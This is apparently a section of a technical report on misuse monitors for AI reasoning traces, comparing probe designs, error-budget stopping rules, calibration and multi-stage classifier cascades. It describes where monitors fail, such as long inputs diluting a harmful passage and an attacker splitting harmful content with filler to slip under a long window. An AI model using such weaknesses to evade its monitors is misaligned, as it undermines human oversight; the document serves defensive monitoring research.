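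Let $v_j$ be the probe's score at token $j$, and $a_j$ a positive weight that the probe learns to give it. The main designs are:

- A mean probe averages the scores of all tokens.
- An exponential moving average (EMA) probe smooths the scores and takes the highest smoothed value.
- An attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole input, $\sum_j a_jv_j/\sum_j a_j$.
- A MultiMax probe takes the single highest score, $\max_j v_j$.
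- A maximum-of-rolling-means probe takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, then the highest of these averages:

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_jv_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_j}.$$

The last three can use several "heads", which are parallel sets of learned scores and weights whose results the probe adds together.

The earlier paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, introduced the EMA probe because averaging over a long input can hide a short dangerous passage. That paper also covered only prompts.

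| Probe | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| EMA | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The researchers made the long harmless prompts by adding code repositories to requests from the short test set, so the prompts in the two false alarm columns are closely related. MultiMax's false alarm rate rose 26-fold on the long prompts. This would be expected of a rule based on the highest score, although the added code may also have contained confusing material. The EMA probe flagged even more of the long harmless prompts. A likely reason is that its average depends mostly on recent scores. With $\alpha=0.5$, the latest four carry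 94% of the weight.

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe raised no false alarms on the 812 long harmless prompts but missed 87.88% of the long attacks. These results contradict their statement that attention weighting triggers too often on long inputs. A likely explanation is that the ordinary tokens in a long input dilute the harmful passage's share of the weight. If a harmful passage has 100 tokens, each with 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, it gets about 60% of the total weight in a 10,000-token input but only 1.6% in a 900,000-token input.

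The rolling-means probe avoids this dilution because each average covers only ten tokens, and it avoids most of MultiMax's false alarms because one high score is usually not enough to trigger an alarm. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts had similar error rates, 1.17% for false alarms and 1.34% for misses, but training cost 22 times as much. When the researchers gave misses less weight in setting the threshold, the rolling-means probe's false alarm rate fell to 0.37% and its miss rate rose to 9.96%.

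Averaging scores over ten tokens doesn't help with harmless text that sounds dangerous throughout. On harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, the false alarm rate was 11.48% for the rolling-means probe, 75.41% for the EMA probe and 3.28% for MultiMax.

### How scores move across a reasoning trace

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* ran probes at every token of reasoning traces from seven open models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score from a single token's activations changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. With changes this large, a long harmless trace will probably contain some very high scores, so an alarm based on the highest score would be nearly useless.

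The researchers also tried pooling, which combines activations from all the tokens so far. Average pooling gave a smooth score that became less responsive as the trace grew. After 1,000 tokens, each new token contributes only a thousandth of the average. Max pooling, which was also stable, keeps the strongest value so far of each of many internal features and calculates a score from all of them. Unlike a running maximum of the scores, this score can fall, because a later passage may strengthen a feature that counts against harm.

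Average pooling and max pooling both predicted harmful answers much better than the last token alone did. Across 28 combinations of model and training data, the AUC, which is not a false alarm rate, averaged 0.913 for average pooling, 0.925 for max pooling and 0.72 for the last token. The last token did worst in every combination.

The path of the score over time, which the researchers call a probe trajectory, also helped predict harmful answers. Predictions improved gradually as more of the trace became available. The most useful features of the trajectory described where the score settled, such as its final value and the ratio of that value to the peak. These features suit the problem of exploratory thoughts, because a trace in which the model considers a harmful plan and rejects it should have a high peak and a low ending. An alarm triggered by the peak ignores the ending, but a streaming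 classifier would have to wait for the ending to use it.

A classifier can also use several windows at once. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) includes a version that keeps moving averages of the model's activations with both short and long memories, and learns how much weight to give each average at every token. Its versions with memory detected harmful responses better than a version that scored each token alone. To reduce the number of checks, *PGuard* can also report a score only once every few tokens while still updating its memory at every token.

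### What a longer window costs

Suppose harmless tokens score $b$, harmful tokens score $a$, and the threshold $\lambda$ lies between the two. The average of the latest $M$ scores reaches the threshold once the window contains

$$k=M\,\frac{\lambda-b}{a-b}$$

harmful tokens. This number is both the delay before an alarm and the length of the shortest harmful passage that can trigger one. With $a=0.9$, $b=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.7$, it is 12 tokens for a window of 16, and 120 tokens, or about five sentences, for a window of 160. An attacker could exploit a long window by asking the model to separate short harmful passages with harmless filler.

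A window of 16 tokens is shorter than a typical sentence. It can smooth out a jump in the score on the word "webshell", but a two-sentence description of an attack will fill it, even if the model rejects the idea in the third sentence. A window long enough to smooth out that description would also hide two sentences of real instructions. Averaging measures how long the score stays high, so it can't distinguish between passages of equal length that get equally high scores.

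Scoring larger units of text doesn't have to cause a long delay. Yu and colleagues built a guard that checks once per sentence, and it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences. But as the *SingProbe Technical Report* points out, most unsafe responses in existing datasets become harmful near the start. The result is therefore little evidence of how the guard would handle misuse that appears late in a long trace.

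Averaging alone leaves too many false alarms when misuse is rare. The rolling-means probe has a false alarm rate of 0.7% on short prompts, and at that rate precision in the running example would be only about 1.3%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both combine their probes with a second classifier that takes more compute to run. Averaging also doesn't guarantee a limit on the trace-level false alarm rate, because each additional window is another chance for the average to cross the threshold.

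## Stopping rules that limit false alarms over a whole trace

A developer can guarantee a limit on false alarms over a whole trace by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate per trace, which statisticians call an error budget, and then deriving a rule for each check from that rate. In the running example, a budget of 0.05% allows about 500 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless traces.

### Dividing the budget equally

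The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the false alarm rate allowed for the whole trace by the number of checks. If the limit is 0.05% and there are 200 checks, the rate allowed for each check is 0.00025%, or one false alarm in 400,000 checks. The trace-level rate then stays within 0.05% no matter how the scores are related, because it cannot exceed the per-check rate times the number of checks.

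This certainty reduces detection when neighbouring scores are correlated. Suppose that flagged harmless traces cross the threshold ten times on average. The equal split then produces a trace-level false-alarm rate of 0.005%, a tenth of the budget, so the developer could have allowed ten times as many crossings. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, allowing these extra crossings lowers the threshold from 4.56 standard deviations above the average to 4.06. If the highest score in a harmful trace averages 5 on the same scale, with a standard deviation of 1, the lower threshold raises the detection rate from 67% to 83%.

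Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured this waste in a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. A stage erred if its set of plausible labels omitted the true one. Directly counting how often either stage erred gave a limit 13.7% tighter than Bonferroni's, but a looser one when the sample was too small. The potential waste grows with the number of checks, from at most half the budget for two equally reliable stages to nearly all of it for two hundred overlapping checks.

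### How clinical trials spend the budget

Researchers who test a treatment repeatedly as results arrive also analyze overlapping data. Unlike the developer of a classifier, they know mathematically how the results at each look depend on those at the previous one, so they can calculate limits that use the whole budget. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares three sets of limits for a trial with five evenly spaced looks and an overall budget of 5%.

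| Method | p-value needed at the first four looks | p-value needed at the last look |
|---|---|---:|
| Equal split | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pocock | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Peto | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | Very small at first, then rising | 0.04 |

Pocock's method uses the same limit at every look, as an equal split does, but the limit can be 0.016 instead of 0.01 because each look includes the data from earlier ones. O'Brien and Fleming's limits keep most of the allowed false-alarm probability for the end, when the results are most stable.

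Lan and DeMets made the timing flexible with a spending function, which gives how much of the budget a trial may have used by any point. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives $\alpha\ln(1+(e-1)t)$ as the function that approximates Pocock's limits, where $t$ is the fraction of the planned data collected so far and $\alpha$ is the budget. The O'Brien-Fleming version is $2(1-\Phi(z/\sqrt{t}))$, where $z$ is 1.96 for a budget of 5%.

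| Data collected | Budget spent, Pocock type | Budget spent, O'Brien-Fleming type |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 1.8% | 0.009% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

Spending more of the allowed false-positive rate early lets a trial stop sooner if the effect is large. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove clots in stroke patients, which planned for 690 participants. At the first look, after 174 had completed follow-up, the p-value was 0.004, below the limit of 0.0125, so the researchers stopped enrolling. Early spending also requires a larger trial if the effect is modest. When *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* redesigned a completed cancer trial, the O'Brien-Fleming version needed 702 patients and the Pocock version, which spends more early, needed 838.

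Researchers sometimes set different stopping limits for benefit and harm in clinical trials. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, a protocol for testing chloroquine and other drugs, sets O'Brien-Fleming limits for evidence that a drug works and Pocock limits for evidence that it causes serious side effects. A quarter of the way through, a result must be 4.33 standard errors from zero to show benefit, but only 2.37 to show harm. The developer of a reasoning monitor also has to choose how strict the early limits should be. Strict early limits would prevent many false alarms on exploratory thoughts that the model later rejects, but they would also delay alarms on misuse that is obvious from the start.

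Spending functions are hard to apply to reasoning traces because nobody knows in advance how long a trace will be. If a developer planned for 2,000 checks and a trace ended after 200, the Pocock-type function would have used 16% of the allowed false-alarm probability and the O'Brien-Fleming type almost none. The limits used in clinical trials are also exact because they rely on a mathematical description of how scores overlap, which the developer doesn't have.

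### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, can be run without fixing the number of observations in advance. After each observation, it calculates how many times more likely the data so far would be under one hypothesis than under the other. It stops when this likelihood ratio is high enough or low enough.

Suppose a classifier marks 10% of sentences as suspicious in harmless traces and 60% in harmful ones, with each sentence marked independently. The ratio starts at 1. Each marked sentence multiplies it by 60/10, or 6, and each unmarked sentence multiplies it by 40/90, or about 0.44.

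| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspicious | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 2.7 | 16 | 96 | 576 | 3,456 |

For a false alarm rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$, Wald's approximate thresholds are $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ for raising an alarm and $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ for clearing the trace. With a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, the alarm threshold is a likelihood ratio of 90, which this trace passes at sentence 4. Making the false alarm rate twenty times lower, at 0.05%, raises the threshold to 1,800 and delays the alarm by two suspicious sentences, to sentence 6.

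The test assumes that a trace is harmful or harmless throughout. Clearing a trace early would be unwise, since the model may turn to something harmful later. Even if the developer never clears a trace, a harmless opening builds up evidence of harmlessness that later misuse has to outweigh. In this example, a typical harmful trace passes 90 after about six sentences, but after 40 harmless sentences, passing 90 would take about 35 harmful ones.

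A related method called CUSUM solves this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses a learned version to detect where in a response a model starts making things up, and compares detectors' delays at equal false alarm rates. But each reset gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm, so a fixed CUSUM threshold does not limit the trace-level false alarm rate when traces can be any length.

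### Vaccine surveillance under an error budget

Wald's test also needs a specific alternative, such as 60% of sentences being suspicious. Researchers monitoring a new vaccine rarely know how much it might raise the risk of a side effect, so they often use the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which compares no increase in risk with whichever increase best fits the data so far.

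Suppose researchers expect 4 seizures among vaccinated children and find 10. The best-fitting risk is 2.5 times the normal one, and if seizures occur independently, the data are about 24 times as likely at that risk as at the normal one. This ratio is biased upwards because the test chooses the best-fitting risk after seeing the data, so the ratio needs its own threshold. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that researchers calculate this threshold before surveillance begins, using the total probability of a false alarm they will accept, the number of times they will test the data and the amount of data they expect at each test.

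The best-known programme to use MaxSPRT is the US Vaccine Safety Datalink. According to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health insurers set it up in 1990, and it adopted near-real-time testing in 2005. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes how Korean researchers have applied MaxSPRT monthly to COVID-19 vaccines.

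*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reviews a test of MaxSPRT on known drug risks, using six years of records from about eight million insured people. MaxSPRT detected the expected risk for four of five drugs and raised no signal for two drugs included as harmless controls, but two controls are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

An error budget does not protect against a changing baseline. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that when the Datalink's developers tried sequential testing, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. Recorded seizure rates had been rising, probably because the clinics were collecting data better.

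*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* identifies another assumption, that data used in earlier tests do not change. Medical records can violate this assumption when clinics add or correct entries, but reasoning traces satisfy it because the text already written stays the same.

The budgets also cover very different numbers of tests. With a 5% budget for each pairing of a vaccine and a side effect, one in 20 pairings with no real risk gives a false signal. The same budget for each trace would produce about 50,000 false alarms in the running example.

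### E-processes and Ville's inequality

On harmless traces in the worked run, 10% of sentences multiply the likelihood ratio by 6 and 90% multiply it by 4/9. The average multiplier is $0.1\times 6+0.9\times 4/9=1$, so the ratio does not grow on average. It is therefore an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value on harmless traces is at most 1 under any stopping rule.

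Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, explain the idea as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that a hypothesis is wrong. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler is unlikely to become rich. Here the hypothesis is that the trace is harmless. If $E_t$ is the gambler's wealth after check $t$, Ville's inequality gives the limit:

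$$P(E_t\ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any check}\mid\text{harmless})\le\alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $1/\alpha$. If more than a share $\alpha$ of harmless traces got that far, average wealth would exceed $\alpha\times 1/\alpha=1$, which the definition rules out. For a budget of 0.05%, the alarm threshold is therefore $1/0.0005=2{,}000$, however many checks the trace has. In the worked run, the monitor still raises the alarm at sentence 6.

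Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, use this kind of evidence to stop coding agents that are likely to fail. Their monitor learns simple rules, for example that an agent has repeated an action and the action has failed. At each step, $X_s$ is 1 if any rule applies and 0 if none does, and the evidence is

$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}}.$$

Here $p_0$ is a reference rate for how often the rules apply in runs that need no intervention, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $p_0=10\%$ and $e^{\lambda}=13.5$, the multipliers are 6 and 0.44, as in the worked run. On a set of software repair tasks, the monitor saved 34% of tokens and stopped 13.6% of the runs that should have continued.

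Ville's inequality holds only if the evidence has an expected value of at most 1 on harmless traces. Suppose the classifier marks 40% of sentences as suspicious when a penetration tester describes an attack. The evidence in the worked run would then grow by about a quarter per sentence on a typical trace and pass 2,000 after about 33 sentences. Nearly every long trace from that tester would raise a false alarm, despite the nominal limit of 0.05%.

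Lee and colleagues test only whether a signal tends to rise or fall during the trace, so they do not have to estimate how often signals occur. They use this test, which needs no calibration data, to decide when a model can stop reasoning about a mathematics problem. Their guarantee covers the movement of the signal but not whether the answer is right. A misuse monitor built this way would likewise have no guarantee that a rising score means misuse, since the score may also rise steadily during a harmless discussion of an attack.

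### E-valuator

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for stopping agents that are heading for a wrong answer. The method uses the scores that a separate model, called a verifier, gives after each step, and a calibration set of traces with known outcomes. It estimates the evidence from these data and then chooses a threshold that allows for errors in the estimate.

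They use half of the calibration set to train a small classifier for each step. It reads all the scores so far and estimates the probability $\hat g_t$ that the answer will be correct. If $\hat\pi$ is the overall share of correct answers, Bayes' rule converts this probability into a likelihood ratio:

$$M_t=\frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\times\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}.$$

The first factor is the odds of failure after seeing the scores, and the second divides out the odds of failure before seeing them. If the probabilities were exact, this ratio would be an e-process, and no other e-process would accumulate evidence of failure faster, on average, on failing traces.

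Ville's threshold is unreliable when the probabilities are estimated. Sadhuka and colleagues tried a variant of it on six datasets, and its false alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit on four. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold using the other half of the calibration set. For each trace that ended correctly, it records the highest $M_t$ at any step. It then sorts these maximums and picks one as the threshold so that, with a chosen confidence, at most a share $\alpha$ of future correct traces will exceed it. Because each trace contributes only one number, the threshold accounts for the correlation between checks without modeling it, which avoids the waste of an equal split.

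The six datasets cover mathematics and question answering. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the results at a tolerated false alarm rate of 40% were:

| Method | Correct traces flagged | Wrong traces flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verifier's own probability, uncorrected | 60% | 84% |
| Ville-type threshold on estimated ratios | 41% | 84% |
| Calibrated threshold on raw verifier scores | 12% | 36% |
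| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The third method calibrates its threshold the same way as E-valuator but keeps the raw scores. Its false alarm rate was less than a third of the 40% allowed. This is likely because the verifier, a language model asked for a probability, often gives the same round numbers, so a small change in the threshold adds or removes a large group of traces.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) tests a monitor that looks for failing agents and sorts their traces into a limited number of risk levels. With a false alarm limit of 10%, 25 of 48 runs raised no alarm, because so many successful traces had reached the highest risk level that flagging even that level alone would have exceeded the limit. In the best case, the monitor flagged 8.8% of successful traces and 83.7% of failing ones.

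E-valuator also saved computation. On the MATH dataset, with a tolerated false alarm rate of 30%, it flagged wrong traces after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. In another comparison on MATH, stopping early cut the agent's token use by 16% but lowered its accuracy from 57% to 49%.

Even with accurate probabilities, the verifier could still cause many false alarms. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, applied here to 100,000 traces, the verifier gives 99,000 traces a 0.5% chance of success, and 495 of them succeed. It gives the other 1,000 a 50% chance, and 500 succeed. Every probability is accurate, but stopping all traces with less than a 1% chance of success would stop 495 of the 995 successful ones.

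### How many harmless traces calibration needs

A very low false alarm rate requires a large calibration set. The strictest threshold E-valuator can choose is the highest maximum in the set. The chance that this threshold is still too low is $(1-\alpha)^n$ for $n$ independent harmless traces. For this to be at most $\delta$, the developer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

With 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 5%, and the formula gives nearly the same numbers as the rule of three.

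| Tolerated trace-level rate | Harmless traces needed |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 0.009% | about 33,300 |
| 0.001% | about 299,600 |

With fewer traces, the method never raises an alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibrating a probe on a web-browsing agent. That was too few for a false-alarm budget of either 5% or 10%, so the monitor raised no alarms during the test.

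E-valuator needs about 12,000 harmless traces for a 0.05% false-alarm budget, because it uses only half of them to set the threshold. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues set a stricter $\delta$ of a tenth of the tolerated rate to guard against an unlucky calibration set. At 0.05%, their settings would require about 22,000 harmless traces for the threshold alone.

Using only the minimum of 5,990 traces also leaves much of the false alarm budget unused. The single most suspicious trace sets the threshold, and the true false alarm rate would average about 0.017%, a third of the budget. With about 34,000 traces, the threshold could lie below the ten highest maximums and the average would rise to about 0.032%, so the developer would catch more misuse with the same guarantee.

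Mislabelled traces are especially dangerous near the minimum. If the developer samples 5,990 traces from the running example and assumes they are all harmless, there is a 45% chance that at least one is misuse. One such trace could set the threshold so high that the classifier would miss most other misuse.

### One calibrated threshold

Schirmer and colleagues asked whether the estimated ratios are worth the trouble. They applied a single threshold to the verifier's raw scores and calibrated it in two ways. The first, conformal risk control, limits the average false alarm rate over possible calibration sets. If a threshold flags $k$ of $n$ harmless calibration traces, the rule accepts it when

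$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

and then uses the most sensitive threshold that passes. A 0.05% budget needs only 1,999 harmless traces, but with so few, the true rate would exceed the budget for about 37% of possible calibration sets. The second method, like E-valuator, limits the rate with a chosen confidence.

They compared both with E-valuator at tolerated false alarm rates from 5% to 50%.

| Dataset | Source of the scores | Detection | Timing |
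|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | A model that grades reasoning steps | Similar for the single threshold and E-valuator | Single threshold about halfway through, E-valuator much later |
| FineHarm, single responses | A classifier trained to spot harm token by token | Close to 100%, highest with the single threshold | Single threshold earlier |
| Anthropic Red Teaming, conversations | Llama Guard | Below 80%, highest with E-valuator | Single threshold earlier |

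A version of E-valuator with Ville's threshold exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on the Mistral answers. The other methods stayed within theirs.

The timing result seems to contradict Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that E-valuator raised alarms earlier than a calibrated threshold on all but one dataset. The two studies used different verifiers, which may explain much of the disagreement. Schirmer and colleagues also averaged the delay only over the wrong or harmful traces each monitor caught. If E-valuator caught some difficult traces that the single threshold missed, those traces could have increased its average delay.

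The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. On the Mistral answers, with a tolerated rate of 30%, monitors using the step grader caught more than 90% of wrong answers, while those using the model's own confidence in its words caught about 50%.

Calibrating the single threshold requires only harmless traces, whereas E-valuator also requires harmful ones to estimate its ratios. These experiments did not test this further advantage of the single threshold, which matters when misuse is rare. In the running example, a developer would have to search about three million traces to find 300 cases of misuse. Invented attacks are easier to collect, but ratios estimated from them may be inaccurate for real attacks.

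Schirmer and colleagues can also calibrate the threshold to limit missed detections. A single threshold can guarantee a limit on only one of the two rates. When they set a low limit on misses on MATH, the false alarm rate was high.

### How well the guarantees fit misuse monitoring

The false alarm rates tolerated in these studies are far too high for a large service. In the running example, a classifier with a 5% trace-level false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate would have a precision of 0.18%. The formulas also hold at a false alarm rate of 0.05%, but the published detection rates don't show how much misuse a classifier would catch with such a strict threshold. Much of the evidence also concerns wrong answers, which are common and often visible at several steps. The two harm datasets that Schirmer and colleagues used contain responses and conversations but no reasoning traces.

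Probes can become much less useful when the budget is tight. Gao tested them on high-stakes inputs, such as medical questions, and on requests that a model would refuse. Combined with information from the text, the probes had AUCs of 0.957 on the high-stakes inputs and 0.935 on the requests a model would refuse, but with a 5% budget they caught 64% and 72% of the target cases, respectively.

The guarantees also assume that the monitored traces resemble those in the calibration set. Gao's third test involved agents that might obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds calibrated for at most 10% false alarms flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of 75 harmless test cases. Gao calculates that the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.17% if the test cases had resembled the 100 calibration cases.

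Larger changes can make a guarantee fail completely. Li calibrated traffic classifiers on one dataset and applied them to another. The set of plausible labels never included the true label, although the classifiers' top prediction was correct in up to 78% of cases.

Developers can monitor for such changes, but those monitors raise false alarms too. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) presents one that compares a classifier's recent scores with older ones. Its false alarm rate on varied production traffic was 5.4 times as high without recalibration. A similar monitor in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, but the new material typically made up 11.5% of traffic by the first alarm.

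A much smaller change could push the false alarm rate above a 0.05% limit. If a new customer's harmless work made up 1% of traffic and 10% of those traces raised alarms, the overall false alarm rate would triple to about 0.15%. The developer would probably notice this sooner by counting alarms, which would rise from about 590 to 1,600 per million traces.

Even when a monitor stays within its overall limit on false alarms, they can be concentrated in one group of cases. In Gao's test of agents, a monitor that used only visible text flagged 2.7% of all harmless cases but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

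## Second tests after a first alarm

To keep false alarms below a limit as strict as 0.05%, a developer may have to set the threshold so high that much real misuse goes unflagged. Staged review misses less of it by having a slower, more accurate second test decide which alarms to keep.

### When two tests must agree

With 200 independent checks per trace and a per-check false alarm rate of 0.01%, the classifier in the running example flags 90 of the 100 misuse traces and 19,800 harmless ones. Suppose a second test examines all 19,890 flagged traces and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 true alarms and 396 false ones, so precision rises from 0.45% to 18%, while the detection rate falls from 90% to about 86%.

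In symbols, let $d_1$ and $f_1$ be the first test's detection and false alarm rates, and let $d_2$ and $f_2$ be the shares of true and false alarms that the second test keeps. An alarm has to survive both tests, so the rates multiply:

$$d=d_1d_2,\qquad f=f_1f_2.$$

The odds that a surviving alarm is true are

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d_1}{f_1}\times\frac{d_2}{f_2}.$$

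The second test multiplies the odds of misuse by 95/2, or 47.5. It can only lower the total number of misuse traces caught, because it is not run on the ten that the first test missed.

The developer could also cut false alarms to 396 by raising the first test's threshold. If the highest scores of harmful and harmless traces follow bell curves of equal width, this would lower the detection rate to about 49%. With the second test, the developer gets the same number of false alarms and still catches 86% of misuse, because the second test uses new evidence.

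By the same arithmetic, a third test of equal quality would make nearly all the alarms true:

| Tests passed | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 90 | 19,800 | 0.45% |
| Two | 86 | 396 | 18% |
| Three | 81 | 8 | 91% |

Real tests are unlikely to do this well, because a harmless trace that fools one of them often fools the next.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

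The 2% in this example is the share of the *first test's* false alarms that the second test also flags. A developer who measures the second test on ordinary traffic will usually get a lower figure, because the harmless traces that set off the first test are the ones that look most suspicious.

The table assumes that the second test always flags some share of the first test's false alarms and flags 2% of the rest, the same rate as for ordinary harmless traces.

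| False alarms that always fool both tests | False alarms left | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 396 | 18% |
| 5% | 1,366 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 2,336 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 4,277 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10,098 | 0.8% |

When both tests flag about 2% of harmless traces, the percentage in the left-hand column is almost exactly the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.1, which most researchers would call weak, leaves six times as many false alarms as there would be if the errors were independent.

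Adding more tests of the same kind removes few of these shared errors. In the 5% row, 990 of the remaining 1,366 false alarms are shared errors. If a third test makes the same errors, it reduces the total only to about 1,000, and precision reaches 7.5% instead of 91%.

Two classifiers are likely to make the same errors if they were trained on the same examples or read the same incomplete text. If a penetration tester's permission appears only in the original instructions, a model that reads only the reasoning trace can't find it, however large the model is. Giving the second test the instructions, the rest of the conversation or the account's history may therefore help more than using a larger model.

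HIV screening shows how well confirmation can work when the tests differ. Burke, Brundage and colleagues studied applicants to the US military from areas where infection was very rare (*Measurement of the False Positive Rate in a Screening Program for Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infections*, 1988). The screening programme repeated a positive antibody test and then checked the result with a Western blot, which looks for antibodies to individual proteins of the virus. The researchers found one false positive diagnosis among 135,187 people.

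At that rate, the running example would have about seven false alarms and 86 true alarms, giving a precision of 92%. But the rate is based on only one error, and its 95% upper limit is about one in 24,000, which would give a precision of 67%. It is also an inference that similar results are possible for reasoning traces, which have no physical marker like an antibody for a classifier to detect.

Mammography removes fewer false alarms at the second stage, where doctors mostly follow up a suspicious image with more images. In Ho and colleagues' data on annual digital mammography, 8.2% of examinations led to a false recall and 1.0% to a false recommendation for a biopsy, so about one false alarm in eight remained after the further imaging.

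When two tests disagree, the first is sometimes right. US laboratories now usually begin HIV testing with a test for both antibodies and a viral protein, followed by one for antibodies alone. Someone infected a few weeks earlier may test positive on the first and negative on the second, because the body has not yet made enough antibodies. The laboratory then looks for the virus's genetic material instead of declaring the person uninfected.

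A developer could likewise send disagreements to a third test, but in the running example there would be 19,400 of them, containing four or five cases of misuse. A third test that kept 95% of the true cases and 2% of the false ones would recover about four cases of misuse but nearly double the false alarms, to 784. Precision would fall from 18% to 10%. A third test is worthwhile only if it makes far fewer errors than the tests before it.

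### Anthropic's production cascade

A cascade passes suspicious cases from a classifier that uses little compute to one that uses more. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first stage can have a higher false positive rate because the system escalates flagged cases instead of refusing them. Users therefore never notice most first-stage errors.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models, one about a third of the size and cost of the other. They set the small model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the large model. If running the large model on every exchange costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs about 0.43, with 0.33 for the small model and 0.10 for the large one. The small model accounts for about 77% of the total because it runs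 on every exchange.

Anthropic then replaced the small model in its two-model cascade with a probe, which takes almost no computation to run. In the version described in January 2026, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic in shadow mode, compared with the 0.38% refusal rate reported for the 2025 version. It also used about an eighth of the computation of the two-model cascade.

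Per million exchanges, the probe would escalate 55,000 and the second stage would flag 500 of those, clearing about 99%. The 2025 version would have refused 3,800. Not all of this improvement comes from the second test, because the company also switched to newer models and to classifiers that read the answer together with the prompt. Both figures also count all flags, whether true or false. If misuse were as common as in the running example, at most 100 of the 500 flags could be true.

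A harmless exchange reaches the second stage only if the probe gives it a high score, and that score also counts towards the second decision. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers appeared to pick up complementary signals, and that combining them worked better than using either alone. The separate classifier can therefore correct some of the probe's errors, though the number can't be worked out from the published flag rate.

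### A second opinion only when the probe is unsure

In Google DeepMind's cascade for detecting cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the score is below the lower threshold and raises an alarm if it is above the upper one. A prompted Gemini model decides the cases in between.

When the system consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts, its error rate was lower than the probe's or Gemini's alone, although the error bars were wide. This error rate combines false alarms and misses, and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. A version that used about a fiftieth of Gemini's compute also did better than Gemini alone. That version could have consulted Gemini on at most about 2% of prompts, if they were of typical length.

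A cascade can outperform its more capable component if the less capable one is more reliable on some cases. Here, the probe's most confident decisions must have been right often enough to avoid some of Gemini's mistakes. This is encouraging evidence that the two make different errors, but the tests used user prompts, not reasoning traces.

This rule allows more false alarms than one that requires both tests to agree. Suppose 0.02% of harmless traces score above the upper threshold, another 8% fall in the middle band, and the language model wrongly flags 0.5% of those in the middle band. In the running example, the middle band produces about 400 false alarms and the top band another 200. A better language model could remove only the 400, because traces in the top band are flagged without being sent to it. When misuse is very rare, a developer who cares about precision should therefore set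 the upper threshold extremely high or send the top band for a second test too.

### What happens while the second test runs

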